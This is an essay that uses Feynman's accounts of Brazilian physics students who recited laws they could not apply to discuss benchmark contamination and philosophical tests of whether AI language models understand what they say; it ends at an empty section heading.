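# Feynman's complaint about memorising without understanding, and how it bears on testing AI systems

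## What Feynman reported from Brazil

Richard Feynman (1918–1988) was an American theoretical physicist who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrically charged matter interact. He visited Brazil several times between 1949 and 1966, and taught physics in Rio de Janeiro during his longest stay, in 1951 and 1952. Many of his students could state the laws of physics word for word but did not recognise an example of one when he showed it to them. He concluded that they had memorised the subject without understanding it, and he blamed the way Brazilian schools and universities taught and examined.

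People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar difficulty. A system that has learned from textbooks can reproduce what is in them, so a correct definition is weak evidence about what else it can do. The details of Feynman's report matter because his examples are specific enough to turn into tests.

Feynman told the story at length at least twice. The earlier version is in his keynote speech at a conference on physics education in Rio, *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (Feynman, 1963). The fuller version is in his memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (Feynman, 1997), first published in 1985.

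### The polaroid and the bay

The students in Feynman's course on electricity and magnetism were advanced, and most were going to be teachers. He noticed that they would answer a question instantly but have no answer when he asked what seemed to him the same question in other words. His example in both accounts involves polarised light.

Light is a wave in which an electric field vibrates crosswise to the direction of travel. In direct sunlight the field vibrates in every crosswise direction, while in polarised light it vibrates in only one. Polaroid is a plastic sheet that lets through only light whose field vibrates along a particular direction. The class matched the directions of two sheets by turning one until the most light came through. Feynman then asked how to find the actual direction with a single sheet.

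For that one needs light whose polarisation one already knows, and there was a bay full of it outside the window. By Brewster's law, light reflecting off a transparent material is completely polarised when it strikes at an angle θ, measured from the perpendicular to the surface, such that

tan θ = n

where n is the material's refractive index, a measure of how much it slows light. For water n is about 1.33, so the angle is about 53 degrees from the vertical, which puts the sun about 37 degrees above the horizon.

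At Brewster's angle, the reflected ray is at right angles to the ray that enters the water. Snell's law of refraction, sin θ = n sin r, then has r = 90° − θ, which gives sin θ = n cos θ and so the formula tan θ = n. The reflected light is polarised because of this right angle. It comes from charges in the water that the incoming wave shakes, and a shaking charge sends out no light along the line of its motion. The part of the wave that vibrates in the vertical plane containing the two rays shakes the charges along the line of the reflected ray, so the reflection contains only light that vibrates horizontally. At other angles the polarisation is only partial, but the glare still brightens and dims as one turns a polaroid in front of it. Feynman's question can therefore be answered by turning the sheet until the glare is dimmest, when the sheet's direction of polarisation is vertical.

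Nobody in the class found this. Feynman hinted that they should look at the light reflected from the bay, but they said nothing. He asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle, and they gave him the definition, the direction of the polarisation and the tangent formula, but still had no answer. They exclaimed that the light was polarised only after he told them to look at the bay through the polaroid and turn it.

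Feynman thought the students did not know that "a medium with an index" meant a material such as water, or that the direction of the light was the direction in which they were looking. In the 1963 lecture he compared them to a book, in which a reader can find "Brewster's Law" in the index but not "sun reflecting on bay". He called the wording or situation that prompts a stored answer the "entrance clue" (here shortened to "cue"), and he thought the memorised material was useless with the wrong one. Recitation is a fair name for what the students were doing, which was producing a stored correct statement in answer to its usual cue. A person who recites a statement may or may not also be able to use it.

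In a smaller example from the lecture, students learned that there were four kinds of telescope, what each was called and what sort of image it forms. They then passed an examination that asked for the four kinds. Feynman admitted that he could not have answered it because he did not know how many kinds there were or their names, though he knew how to build a telescope and what it could and could not do.

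### At the engineering school

Feynman also sat in on a lecture for engineers. The professor slowly dictated a sentence that translates as "Two bodies are considered equivalent if equal torques will produce equal acceleration." The students wrote it down and checked their copies as the professor repeated it. Feynman believed he was the only one in the room who knew what the professor was talking about, and he had found it hard to work out.

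The subject was moment of inertia. A torque is a turning force, and a body's moment of inertia I determines how quickly a given torque sets it spinning: torque = I × angular acceleration. Equal torques therefore produce equal angular accelerations in two bodies exactly when their moments of inertia are equal, which is what the dictated sentence means. A small weight of mass m at a distance d from the axis adds md² to the moment of inertia, so a weight hung on a door 80 centimetres from the hinge resists a push on the door sixteen times as much as the same weight at 20 centimetres. Feynman had waited in vain for some mention of a door with weights on it.

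After the lecture, Feynman asked a student what he did with his notes. The student said he would study them for the exam. He expected it to be easy and could already name one of the questions, "When are two bodies equivalent?" The student then read the answer from his notebook.

Feynman also listened to an oral entrance examination in which one candidate did brilliantly. He defined diamagnetism perfectly. When the examiners asked what happens to light that passes at an angle through a sheet of material with a certain thickness and refractive index, he said that it comes out parallel to its original path but displaced, and he worked out the displacement in front of them. Afterwards Feynman asked him for an example of a diamagnetic substance, and he couldn't give one. Magnets weakly repel diamagnetic substances, which include water and copper. Feynman then asked what would happen to the image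 of something on the table if he looked at it through a book made of glass and tilted the book. The candidate said that the image would turn through twice the angle of the tilt.

That is the rule for a mirror. For a slab of thickness t the sideways shift is

shift = t sin(i − r) / cos r

where i is the angle at which the light strikes and r the angle at which it travels inside the glass. A glass book 3 centimetres thick (n = 1.5), tilted by 30 degrees, would move the image about 6 millimetres to one side. The candidate had just derived this relation, or something close to it, for "material with a certain index". He did not see that a piece of glass was such a material.

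He is the most instructive person in the memoir because he did more than recite; he worked out a calculation on the spot. He could reason from the law once somebody had described the situation in its terms, but he failed at the earlier step of describing an object on a table in those terms. A test of calculation alone would have missed this gap, just as his examiners did.

### The lecture at the end of the year

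At the end of the academic year, the students invited Feynman to talk about his experience of teaching in Brazil. Professors and government officials came too, and he told the audience that no science was being taught in the country. He said he had noticed how many children bought physics books and wondered why so much study produced so few physicists.

Feynman used a comparison to explain. A scholar who loves Greek arrives in a country where everybody studies it. At an examination he asks a student what Socrates thought about the relation between truth and beauty, and the student cannot answer. He then asks what Socrates told Plato in the Third Symposium (a dialogue Feynman made up), and the student recites all of it in beautiful Greek, even though the passage is about the relation between truth and beauty. The students had learned to pronounce letters, then words, then paragraphs, but nobody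 had told them that the sounds meant anything.

He then held up the first-year physics textbook, which was well regarded there. Its only experimental results were the distances a ball had rolled down a slope after one second, two seconds, three and so on. The numbers scattered a little above and below the theoretical values, as measurements do, and the acceleration calculated from them matched the expected value. Feynman objected that a real ball would have given five-sevenths of that value.

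The reason is that a rolling ball has to spin as well as travel. Let a solid ball of mass m and radius r roll from rest down a slope, dropping through a height h. Gravity supplies the energy mgh, which divides between forward motion and rotation:

mgh = ½mv² + ½Iω²

For a solid ball I = (2/5)mr², and a ball that rolls without slipping turns at the rate ω = v/r. The rotation therefore takes (1/5)mv², the total is (7/10)mv², and v² = (10/7)gh. A block that slides without friction puts everything into forward motion and reaches v² = 2gh. A body that accelerates steadily from rest over a distance s satisfies v² = 2as, so the accelerations stand in the same ratio as the squared speeds:

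a(rolling) / a(sliding) = (10/7) / 2 = 5/7

The result does not depend on the ball's mass or radius, or on the slope, so a different ball would not explain the textbook's figures. On a slope where a frictionless block accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the block covers 0.5, 2 and 4.5 metres in the first one, two and three seconds, while the ball covers about 0.36, 1.43 and 3.21. A shortfall of 29 per cent is too large to be measurement error. (On a very steep slope the ball skids and loses less, but with a friction coefficient of 0.3 that begins only at about 46 degrees, much steeper than a classroom ramp.) Feynman inferred that nobody had ever rolled the ball, and that somebody had added invented scatter to the formula for a sliding body. If so, the textbook's author made the same kind of mistake as the candidate with the glass, using a correct law without seeing that it did not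 cover the situation. The formula for a sliding body leaves out moment of inertia, which the engineers were taking down from dictation.

Next he offered to open the book anywhere and show what was wrong with it. He landed on an entry that defined triboluminescence as the light emitted when crystals are crushed. Feynman objected that this only explained a word with other words. It told the reader nothing about nature, such as which crystals emit light or why, and no student could go home and try it. He suggested saying instead that if you crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark, you see a bluish flash, that some other crystals do the same, that nobody knows why, and that this is called triboluminescence. His version also defines the word, but it starts with something a reader can try at home and admits what physicists had not explained.

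### What he blamed, and what he did not claim

Feynman mostly blamed incentives. The examinations rewarded students for repeating dictated sentences, so they learned the sentences. In his course on mathematical methods for engineers, about eight of some eighty students handed in the first assignment. A delegation told him that they could study without doing problems and that the arithmetic he had started with was beneath them, but he decided that they could not do the work.

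The students did not ask questions either. One explained that if he asked a question in class, the others would later accuse him of wasting their time. Feynman thought that everybody pretended to follow, so nobody could find out that the others were lost too. In 1963 he described the students' isolation from one another as the second great problem, after memorisation. The system also reproduced itself, because people who passed examinations then taught others to pass them. The class that had failed to recognise the bay consisted largely of future teachers.

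Feynman accepted memorising as one way to learn, though readers of the memoir can easily miss this. In the keynote he said he was "not against memorizing" and that many things, such as 7 × 8 = 56, could usefully be learned that way. He objected to memorising as the only method, because so little of physics remained when it was taught that way. He also thought the trouble extended beyond Brazil and Latin America. The keynote opens by calling it part of the problem of "teaching anything anywhere", for which nobody had a satisfactory solution. He did not blame the failure on a lack of intelligence. He remarked in the keynote that some students were stupid, but in the memoir he describes the class as intelligent people who had done a lot of work.

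### How good the evidence is

All of this is one visitor's recollection. Ralph Leighton wrote in the preface to Feynman's memoir that he had collected its stories informally over seven years of drumming with Feynman, and stories told to amuse a friend tend to become embellished. The dates are also uncertain. In his own note at the front of the book, Feynman gives the stay as half a year in 1951, while the Brazilian physicist José Maria Filardo Bassalo (2019), in *Feynman, o Ensino de Física no Brasil e a Cerveja Brasileira*, dates it from August 1951 to June 1952. Feynman was already unsure of the dates in 1966, when he hesitantly accepted ten months in a conversation recorded for the American Institute of Physics (Weiner, 1966, *Interview of Richard Feynman*).

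The accounts also differ on some scenes. In the memoir, the head of the science education department stands up after the end-of-year talk and says that Brazilian education has a cancer. Bassalo, who draws on a biography by the historian Jagdish Mehra, places that remark at the 1963 conference, eleven years later. He also gives a different version of the exchange with the engineering student, in which Feynman asks whether the dictated theorem has to do with moment of inertia and the student replies that nobody ever taught him that. Mehra had interviewed Feynman, so both versions may come from Feynman himself.

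The bay story is better supported than some of the others because Feynman told it publicly in Rio in 1963, to an audience of physics teachers who could have objected. He also described the dictated lectures and the fear of asking questions in that speech. The candidate with the glass book, the textbook's rolling ball and the triboluminescence entry come only from later tellings. The memoir does not name the textbook, so a reader cannot use it to look up the figures.

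Even if Feynman's account is entirely accurate, it covers only one class, one lecture, one candidate and one notebook. He never reported trying the bay question on American students of the same standing, so there is no way to tell how much of the students' silence was particular to Brazil. Physics teachers in the United States later built tests that found comparable gaps among their own students. Feynman also heard secondhand that somebody at the State Department, which had asked him for a report, thought him naive and ignorant of Brazil's problems.

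Feynman's best-known evidence is weaker than he supposed. At the end of the talk he conceded that he might be wrong, since two students in his class had done very well and he knew a good physicist who had been educated entirely in Brazil. One of the students then said he had come from Germany that year, and the other had a similar story. The physicist explained that the professors had left the university during the war and that he had learned everything by reading alone. Feynman counted this as a complete failure of the system. These explanations did remove his counterexamples, but three people are a very small sample, students who cross an ocean to study are hardly typical of any country, and the physicist taught himself from books.

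A later account supports Feynman's general picture more than his blanket verdict. In *Impressions of Engineering Education in the Southern Tier*, the American chemical engineer L. E. Scriven described a visit to Brazil, Argentina and Chile in 1969, seventeen years after Feynman's stay. He wrote that engineering students there had long been used to copying dictated notes, repeating them in examinations and never working a problem. When young reformers changed this, some students protested, and he heard that the protests in Santa Fe and Valparaíso were destructive. He found the new graduate school of engineering in Rio quite different. It was informal, and he called its best students very good indeed.

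Scriven referred his readers to a September 1969 article in *Science* by the Brazilian physicist H. Moysés Nussenzveig, which he thought described the norm in Latin American universities plainly. Scriven did not say that Nussenzveig confirmed the classroom stories, so the reference supports little more than a poor general picture. Nussenzveig was also not a detached observer. In a note recommending a Brazilian collection of Feynman's texts, he recalled defending his doctoral thesis twice, once at the University of São Paulo and once, at his supervisor's request, for Feynman, who passed him. His career is also evidence against the idea that a Brazilian education could not produce a physicist.

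Feynman had earlier been less severe about physics in Brazil. *Uma entrevista de Feynman, em 1949, sobre a eletrodinâmica quântica* (Ildeu de Castro Moreira, 2026) reprints a newspaper interview from the end of his first visit, which lasted six weeks. In it he praised the new physics research centre in Rio and predicted great things for it. Some of this may have been a departing guest's politeness, but the two judgements are compatible because the praise was for researchers and the later complaint was about classrooms.

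Brazilian physicists have on the whole accepted the complaint. Bassalo quotes a colleague, Liacir dos Santos Lucena, who considered Feynman the main person responsible for modernising physics teaching in Brazil. An earlier study by Moreira, *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil* (2018), examined what influence the talks of 1952 and 1963 may have had there, and ended with a translation of the second. The physicist and historian Olival Freire (2014), in *Feynman*, a review of a Brazilian biography of the same name, found some of Feynman's opinions on science and society naive and even prejudiced. He also commended the biographers for repudiating the memoir's vulgar language about Brazilian women. But he thought Feynman's criticism of bookish physics teaching was correct. The episodes are best read as well-observed examples of a kind of failure that certainly exists, though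 they do not measure how common it was in Rio in 1952.

### Keywords, language models and benchmarks

The class could define Brewster's angle but could say nothing about the water. To explain why, Feynman compared asking for the definition to entering the right keywords into a computer. He meant a machine that looks up a word and returns its entry, or nothing if there is no entry.

Large language models, the AI systems that people now ask physics questions, work differently. Developers first train a model to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's many internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Developers then usually train it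 further to answer questions and reason through problems. The resulting model has no index of entries. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but it also composes sentences that no one has written before.

The main sign that Feynman's students didn't understand was that they fell silent, and language models mostly don't show this sign. Given an unfamiliar cue, a model will usually produce something fluent. It is more like the candidate who said with full confidence that the image would turn through twice the angle. The tester has to know the physics well enough to see that this answer would be right for a mirror.

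Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answer keys. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but they have the same weakness as the engineering exam, where the student already had the question and its answer in his notebook. In AI testing, this problem is called contamination, and it occurs when a model's training text contains test questions or close copies of them. The model may then answer from what it saw in training, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it could have answered correctly otherwise.

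Feynman's memoir has been in print since 1985, and teachers have put the Brazilian chapter on the web. A model trained on a large part of the web was therefore very probably trained on his question about looking at sunlight on the bay at Rio through a polaroid, along with the explanation. If it answers that question correctly, it may be applying Brewster's law or repeating Feynman.

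## What it means to know the words of a theory but not its content

To distinguish a person who applies Brewster's law from one who only repeats it, we need to explain what the first has that the second lacks. Feynman's complaint that the triboluminescence entry gave only "what a word means in terms of other words" is a start, but it applies to every dictionary.

Feynman took the point further in a 1966 talk to American science teachers, which *The Physics Teacher* later printed as *What is Science?* (1969). When he was a boy, another child pointed to a bird, told him it was a brown-throated thrush, and said his father couldn't be teaching him much science. But his father had already told him the bird's name in several languages (the German one, "halsenflugel", isn't a real German word) and had added that someone who knew all the names would know something about people but nothing about the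 bird. His father then told him about the bird itself: it sings, teaches its young to fly, and travels a long way in summer, and nobody knows how it finds its way.

The other child could pick out a thrush but knew nothing more about it. The polaroid class had the opposite problem, since the students knew a good deal about polarised reflections but could not pick one out. Grasping the content of a theory takes both recognition and knowledge. Here, it means being able to recognise the things the theory is about, apply the theory to them and draw consequences from it, in cases the person has not met before.

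The talk also has an example that doesn't involve a recognition problem. A first-grade science book showed a wind-up toy dog, a real dog and a motorbike, and asked what made each one move. The teacher's edition gave the answer "energy makes it move." Feynman objected that "God makes it move" would be an equally good answer, and that one could just as well say energy makes it stop. A child who doubted the answer would have no way to argue against it. Feynman's father would have told him that the toy moved because the sun was shining. A child could disagree with that and say it moved because he wound the spring. The father could then ask where the child got the strength to wind it, and the answers would lead through food and plants back to the sun.

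Feynman proposed that teachers test pupils by asking them to explain the lesson "without using the new word which you have just learned". A pupil who has learned only that energy makes the dog move would have nothing to say. The test works well for a first-grader, but a student can memorise a second wording as easily as the first, and paraphrasing is among the things language models do best. The test can also fail people who do understand, since a physicist who uses energy correctly every day may struggle to explain it without the word. Feynman also remarked in passing that to understand energy is to know it well enough to deduce something correctly with it, which is a more useful test.

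### Explanations that fit any observation

"Energy makes it move" is a poor explanation because it would fit whatever the dog did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and on reasoning, made a general rule of this in two essays of 2007, *Fake Explanations* and *Guessing the Teacher's Password*. He begins with a physics teacher who shows a class a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The students feel it and find that the side near the radiator is cool and the far side warm. Asked why, one of them suggests heat conduction. The real reason is that the teacher turned the plate round before they came in. (Yudkowsky took the story from a collection of science jokes, so it illustrates the point and is no evidence for it.)

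The student's answer sounds like physics, but he would have given it just as readily if the near side had been warm. Put as probabilities, "heat conduction" as this student uses it gives each outcome a chance of one half, which is what somebody who knew nothing would give. A physicist who supposes that the plate has been standing there in the ordinary way might put 99 per cent on a warm near side and 1 per cent on a warm far side. By Bayes's rule, the odds on a hypothesis change by the ratio of the probabilities that it and its rival gave to what happened. When the far side turns out warm, the odds on the physicist's supposition, against knowing nothing, therefore fall by a factor of

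0.01 / 0.5 = 1/50

and the physicist starts looking for something else, such as a teacher who moves plates. The student's odds do not change at all, because 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. He has learned nothing from touching the plate and is not even surprised. Yudkowsky calls an answer of this kind a password, a phrase that earns a mark because the teacher is listening for it. He includes himself. At nine he was proud of knowing that light was waves, and he had no idea what a physicist meant by a wave.

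Readers objected in the comments that conduction, unlike magic, has equations behind it, that it is part of the correct explanation for the plate, and that guessing is sensible when "I don't know" earns no marks. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, writing that the phrase can be a first step if the student then uses the equation for heat flow to predict the plate's temperature and checks the prediction with a thermometer.

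The rule needs care in the Brazilian case. Brewster's law is much more precise than "energy makes it move", since it fixes an angle to within a fraction of a degree and rules out nearly everything else. The students could state the law, yet they had no expectation about what they would see if they turned a polaroid in front of the bay. Whether an explanation rules anything out therefore depends on the person who gives it as well as on the words, and an examiner who reads only the words will miss this.

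### Two accounts of understanding

Philosophers of science long had little to say about understanding. Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, considered understanding a subjective by-product of science with no place in its philosophy, as Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) recount in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. Later philosophers disagreed, and several treated understanding as a set of abilities. They usually set aside competence with words and their meanings, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls linguistic understanding. Feynman's students lacked some of both kinds of understanding. They could not use the law because they did not connect "a medium with an index" with water, which is partly a matter of language.

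Alison Hills (2016), a British philosopher, gave the most explicit list in *Understanding Why*. Suppose that q is the reason why p. On her account, someone who understands why p can, in suitable circumstances, do the following:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude that p when told that q
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar but different case
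- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the matching explanation in a similar but different case

In the polaroid class, the students could see that sunlight was reflecting off the water at a suitable angle (q), and Feynman pointed them to it, but they did not conclude that the glare on the bay was polarised (p). His story clearly establishes that failure, though he records nothing about most of the other abilities on Hills's list. He did not ask the students to explain the glare once they had seen it dim, or to say what a polaroid would do to the shine on a wet road.

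Hills wanted to separate understanding why from merely knowing why. Duncan Pritchard, another British philosopher, illustrates the difference with a father who tells his small son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why it burned down, since he has the true reason from a reliable source, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Stephen Grimm and other philosophers hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and they could answer that the boy only needs to know more. On either view, a tester can find out whether the boy understands by asking him for something his father did not tell him.

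The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt starts from theories instead of single facts. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) quotes his criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". He offers this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and it best suits mathematical theories such as those of physics. He and the physicist Dennis Dieks used the example of a gas in a sealed container. Someone who pictures the gas as flying molecules can see, without calculating, that heating it makes them hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. In his *Lectures on Physics*, Feynman approvingly quotes a similar idea from Paul Dirac, who held that he understood an equation if he could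 work out what its solutions were like without solving it.

Brewster's law, tan θ = n, has many consequences of this sort. A larger refractive index means a larger angle from the vertical, so the sun must be lower for its reflection from glass to be fully polarised than for its reflection from water. The experiment fails around noon in Rio in December because the sun is almost overhead, and when light falls straight down and reflects straight back up, nothing distinguishes one horizontal direction from another. Someone who sees these consequences at once understands the theory in de Regt's sense. The candidate with the glass book lacked this understanding, because he could calculate the displacement exactly but could not see that the image would shift sideways.

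de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, insist that intelligibility depends on context and can change with time. A theory that baffles one generation may seem obvious to the next, whose training gives them the skills to handle it. This fits the history of physics, but it makes the criterion harder to use in a test. Before one can call a consequence "characteristic" and expect people to see it, one has to decide which skills they should already have.

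### From an account to an examination

De Regt, with Barman and two other colleagues, turned his account into a plan for a benchmark that people and machines could both take. It would measure how far an agent understands a phenomenon by asking three kinds of question. What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for an explanation, preferably one that nobody can look up, such as why one patient and not another got better. What-if questions ask what would happen if circumstances changed, such as how a stiffer spring would affect the period of a weight oscillating on it, or what would happen if the spring broke. The agent's score would be a weighted total, so understanding comes in degrees, and an agent that can retrieve facts but not reason about changes would get some credit. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers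 off the internet.

The polaroid class would have scored well on the what-questions. The other two kinds may not reveal the failure Feynman saw, because a question about "a spring-mass system" already describes the situation in the theory's terms. Feynman's question about the glass book, which the examination candidate failed to answer correctly, was also a what-if question, but he put it in everyday words. The result therefore depends as much on how the examiners phrase the questions as on which of the three kinds they choose.

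Barman and colleagues also repaired an earlier proposal by Krenn and colleagues, in which a machine teaches a theory to a human student and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the machine is said to understand the theory. But the two explanations can be equally bad. A teacher and student who both recite a dictated sentence would be hard to tell apart until the referee asked about something else. Barman and colleagues would instead test the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

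This design has not produced any results. According to the notes for a November 2025 interview with de Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his colleagues had begun to study whether such a benchmark is possible.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, set a pass mark for understanding instead of measuring its degree. They define a subject as a set of questions, the probability of each question being asked, and a function that scores answers from 0 ("ridiculous") to 1. An agent understands the subject if its average score is high, say at least 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer. "I don't know" is often acceptable, though not for a question as easy as 1 + 1. People judge each other this way too, forgiving a doctor who is unsure but not going back to one who recommends a tourniquet for a headache.

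The second condition is expensive to check. Suppose one wants an agent that will get through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer 95 per cent of the time. Its rate r of ridiculous answers must satisfy (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.0005, or one in two thousand. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, one must ask enough questions that a worse agent would probably have slipped. An agent with rate r gets through n questions without a slip with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

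r ≈ 3/n

so n must be nearly 6,000, all without a single ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is 1,000 questions to establish the average and 10,000 for the ridiculous answers. At their figure of ten dollars for a human to judge each answer, one such examination costs $100,000.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to reduce the number of questions an examiner must ask by having the agent explain its answers. If an agent answers a multiplication problem and also gives a correct general procedure for multiplying, the examiner can credit it with all other multiplication problems and use the remaining questions on something else. This works only if the agent really used the procedure and would use it every time, and they admit that this is optimistic. The students in the polaroid class gave Feynman the correct general law, with the formula, but failed to apply it to light reflected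 from the bay. An examiner who credited them with every case the law covers would have been wrong about that one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham do demand something more definite than a verbal statement, such as program code that the examiner can run. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, has a related doubt about asking a language model why it gave an answer. The explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, like those that some patients with surgically divided brains give for their own odd behaviour.

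Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that the language models of that time did not understand any sizeable subject. Their test can be repeated on later models. The result also depends on the choice of questions. For example, the Brazilian engineers would count as understanding a subject that consisted only of the questions their professor had dictated.

### If the behaviour were perfect

Both proposals judge an agent by what it does, as Feynman did. He complained about missing abilities. His students could not answer certain questions, and better teaching might have enabled them to. Some famous arguments in philosophy are about a different problem, which is whether a machine that answers every question correctly, including the one about the bay, might still lack understanding. No examination could show that it did, because the machine is assumed to pass them all.

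John Searle, an American philosopher, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes against the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

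The usual reply to Searle is that the question should be whether the whole system understands Chinese, not whether the man does. He is only a part of it, like the processor in a computer, and nobody thinks that each neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics replied that one brain might run two sets of processes, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, so questions put to the man in English would reach only the first. This reply seems sound to me, though limited.

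 It blocks the step from the man's ignorance to the system's, although it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands anything.

Ned Block, another American philosopher, described an even simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on how an agent produces its answers, and not on the answers alone.

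Nobody could build Block's machine. If there were only ten sensible things to say at each of a hundred turns, the list would hold 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but his argument only needed the machine to be possible in principle. The size does matter for testing, as the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Any real machine that converses well at length and unpredictably must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so good behaviour remains strong evidence of intelligence even if intelligence is something more than good behaviour. The evidence weakens as the test gets shorter and more predictable, because a smaller lookup table is enough to pass, and the one for the Brazilian engineering examination fitted in a student's notebook.

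Barman and colleagues argue that a system's inner workings do not matter to whether it understands. We test students' understanding by asking them questions, not by inspecting their brains, and it is unclear why understanding should require one particular mechanism. Rapaport argues similarly about intelligence, noting that Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machines by conversation, compared his test to the oral examinations that reveal whether somebody has learnt something "parrot fashion". The argument is persuasive as an account of what understanding is but less so as a guide to testing for it, because examiners know from long experience how people go wrong and have no such experience with a new kind of machine.

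### Whether text alone can teach meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a machine trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They distinguish form, the marks on the page, from meaning, which links those marks to what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language. In their view, the training data contains only form, so the machine has nothing from which to learn those links.

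Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick and cannot help. In a second example, a system reads a vast amount of Java code but never sees what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller argue that it could not learn to run a program.

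One reply to Bender and Koller disputes their idea of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts, which a model could learn from text. "Prime number" is a plausible example, since no one can see or touch a prime number. Another reply is that text contains more than form, because people write about the world and their writing reflects its patterns. Bender and Koller conceded something like this for Java, where a learner has some access to meaning if the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs and the learner can recognise them as tests. Researchers later strengthened this reply by finding that language models recover aspects of the structure of perceived colour from text alone, and that a network trained only on lists of moves can encode the positions on a game board in its internal states.

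The octopus thought experiment is also dated. Bender and Koller tried its bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies, but today's models readily give advice about bears and sticks. A lack of direct experience has therefore held them back less than the story suggests. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, since these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, and many were trained on images too.

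Feynman's students had seen glare on the bay outside their window, but they did not connect it with what they had memorised about polarised light. Experience is therefore not enough to give words content. Bender and Koller claim only that something beyond text is necessary, so the polaroid class neither supports nor undermines their claim.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51 per cent agreed that it could and 49 per cent disagreed. The survey took place before most of today's models existed.

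Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand by means of concepts, compact mental models of what causes what, and they leave open whether language models form anything similar. They also allow that enormous numbers of statistical correlations might serve the same purpose, which they would consider a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Their main warning is about tests. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark that involved choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" hinted at the correct choice. When they altered the questions to remove these hints, BERT did no better than guessing.

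### The Grounding Gap study

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared how people and language models connect words with experience, which psychologists call grounding. The researchers repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models. In the main one, they gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, repeating this ten times per model. Another model then sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words.

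For each category, the researchers measured whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The correlation coefficient they used is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they show no linear relation. Averaged over the four categories, the best model scored about 0.38, and three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.30, 0.26 and 0.26. Two groups of people would agree at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people and fewer emotions and inner states. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the best models scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

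The models did better when the researchers named the category, asking them to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on fourteen dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, against about 0.87 for humans, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. On the 93 words used in both the rating task and the main experiment, the models reached 78 per cent of the human figure when rating and 32 per cent when answering freely. They had much of the information but did not produce it unprompted, which looks a little like the students who knew about polarised reflections but needed the right cue.

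The resemblance is limited, because listing what comes to mind has no right answers. A person who thinks of a courtroom on hearing "justice" and a model that produces "fairness" may be equally good at spotting an injustice. The human figure of 0.97 also comes from comparing the averages of two groups, and a single person who listed four properties per word would score well below it. Replacing the automatic sorting with human judges hardly changed the scores for the three leading models, so the difference between models and people is probably real. But they differ in what they associate with words, whereas Feynman complained that his students could not apply the words they had memorised.

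## Tests that physics teachers built to catch recitation

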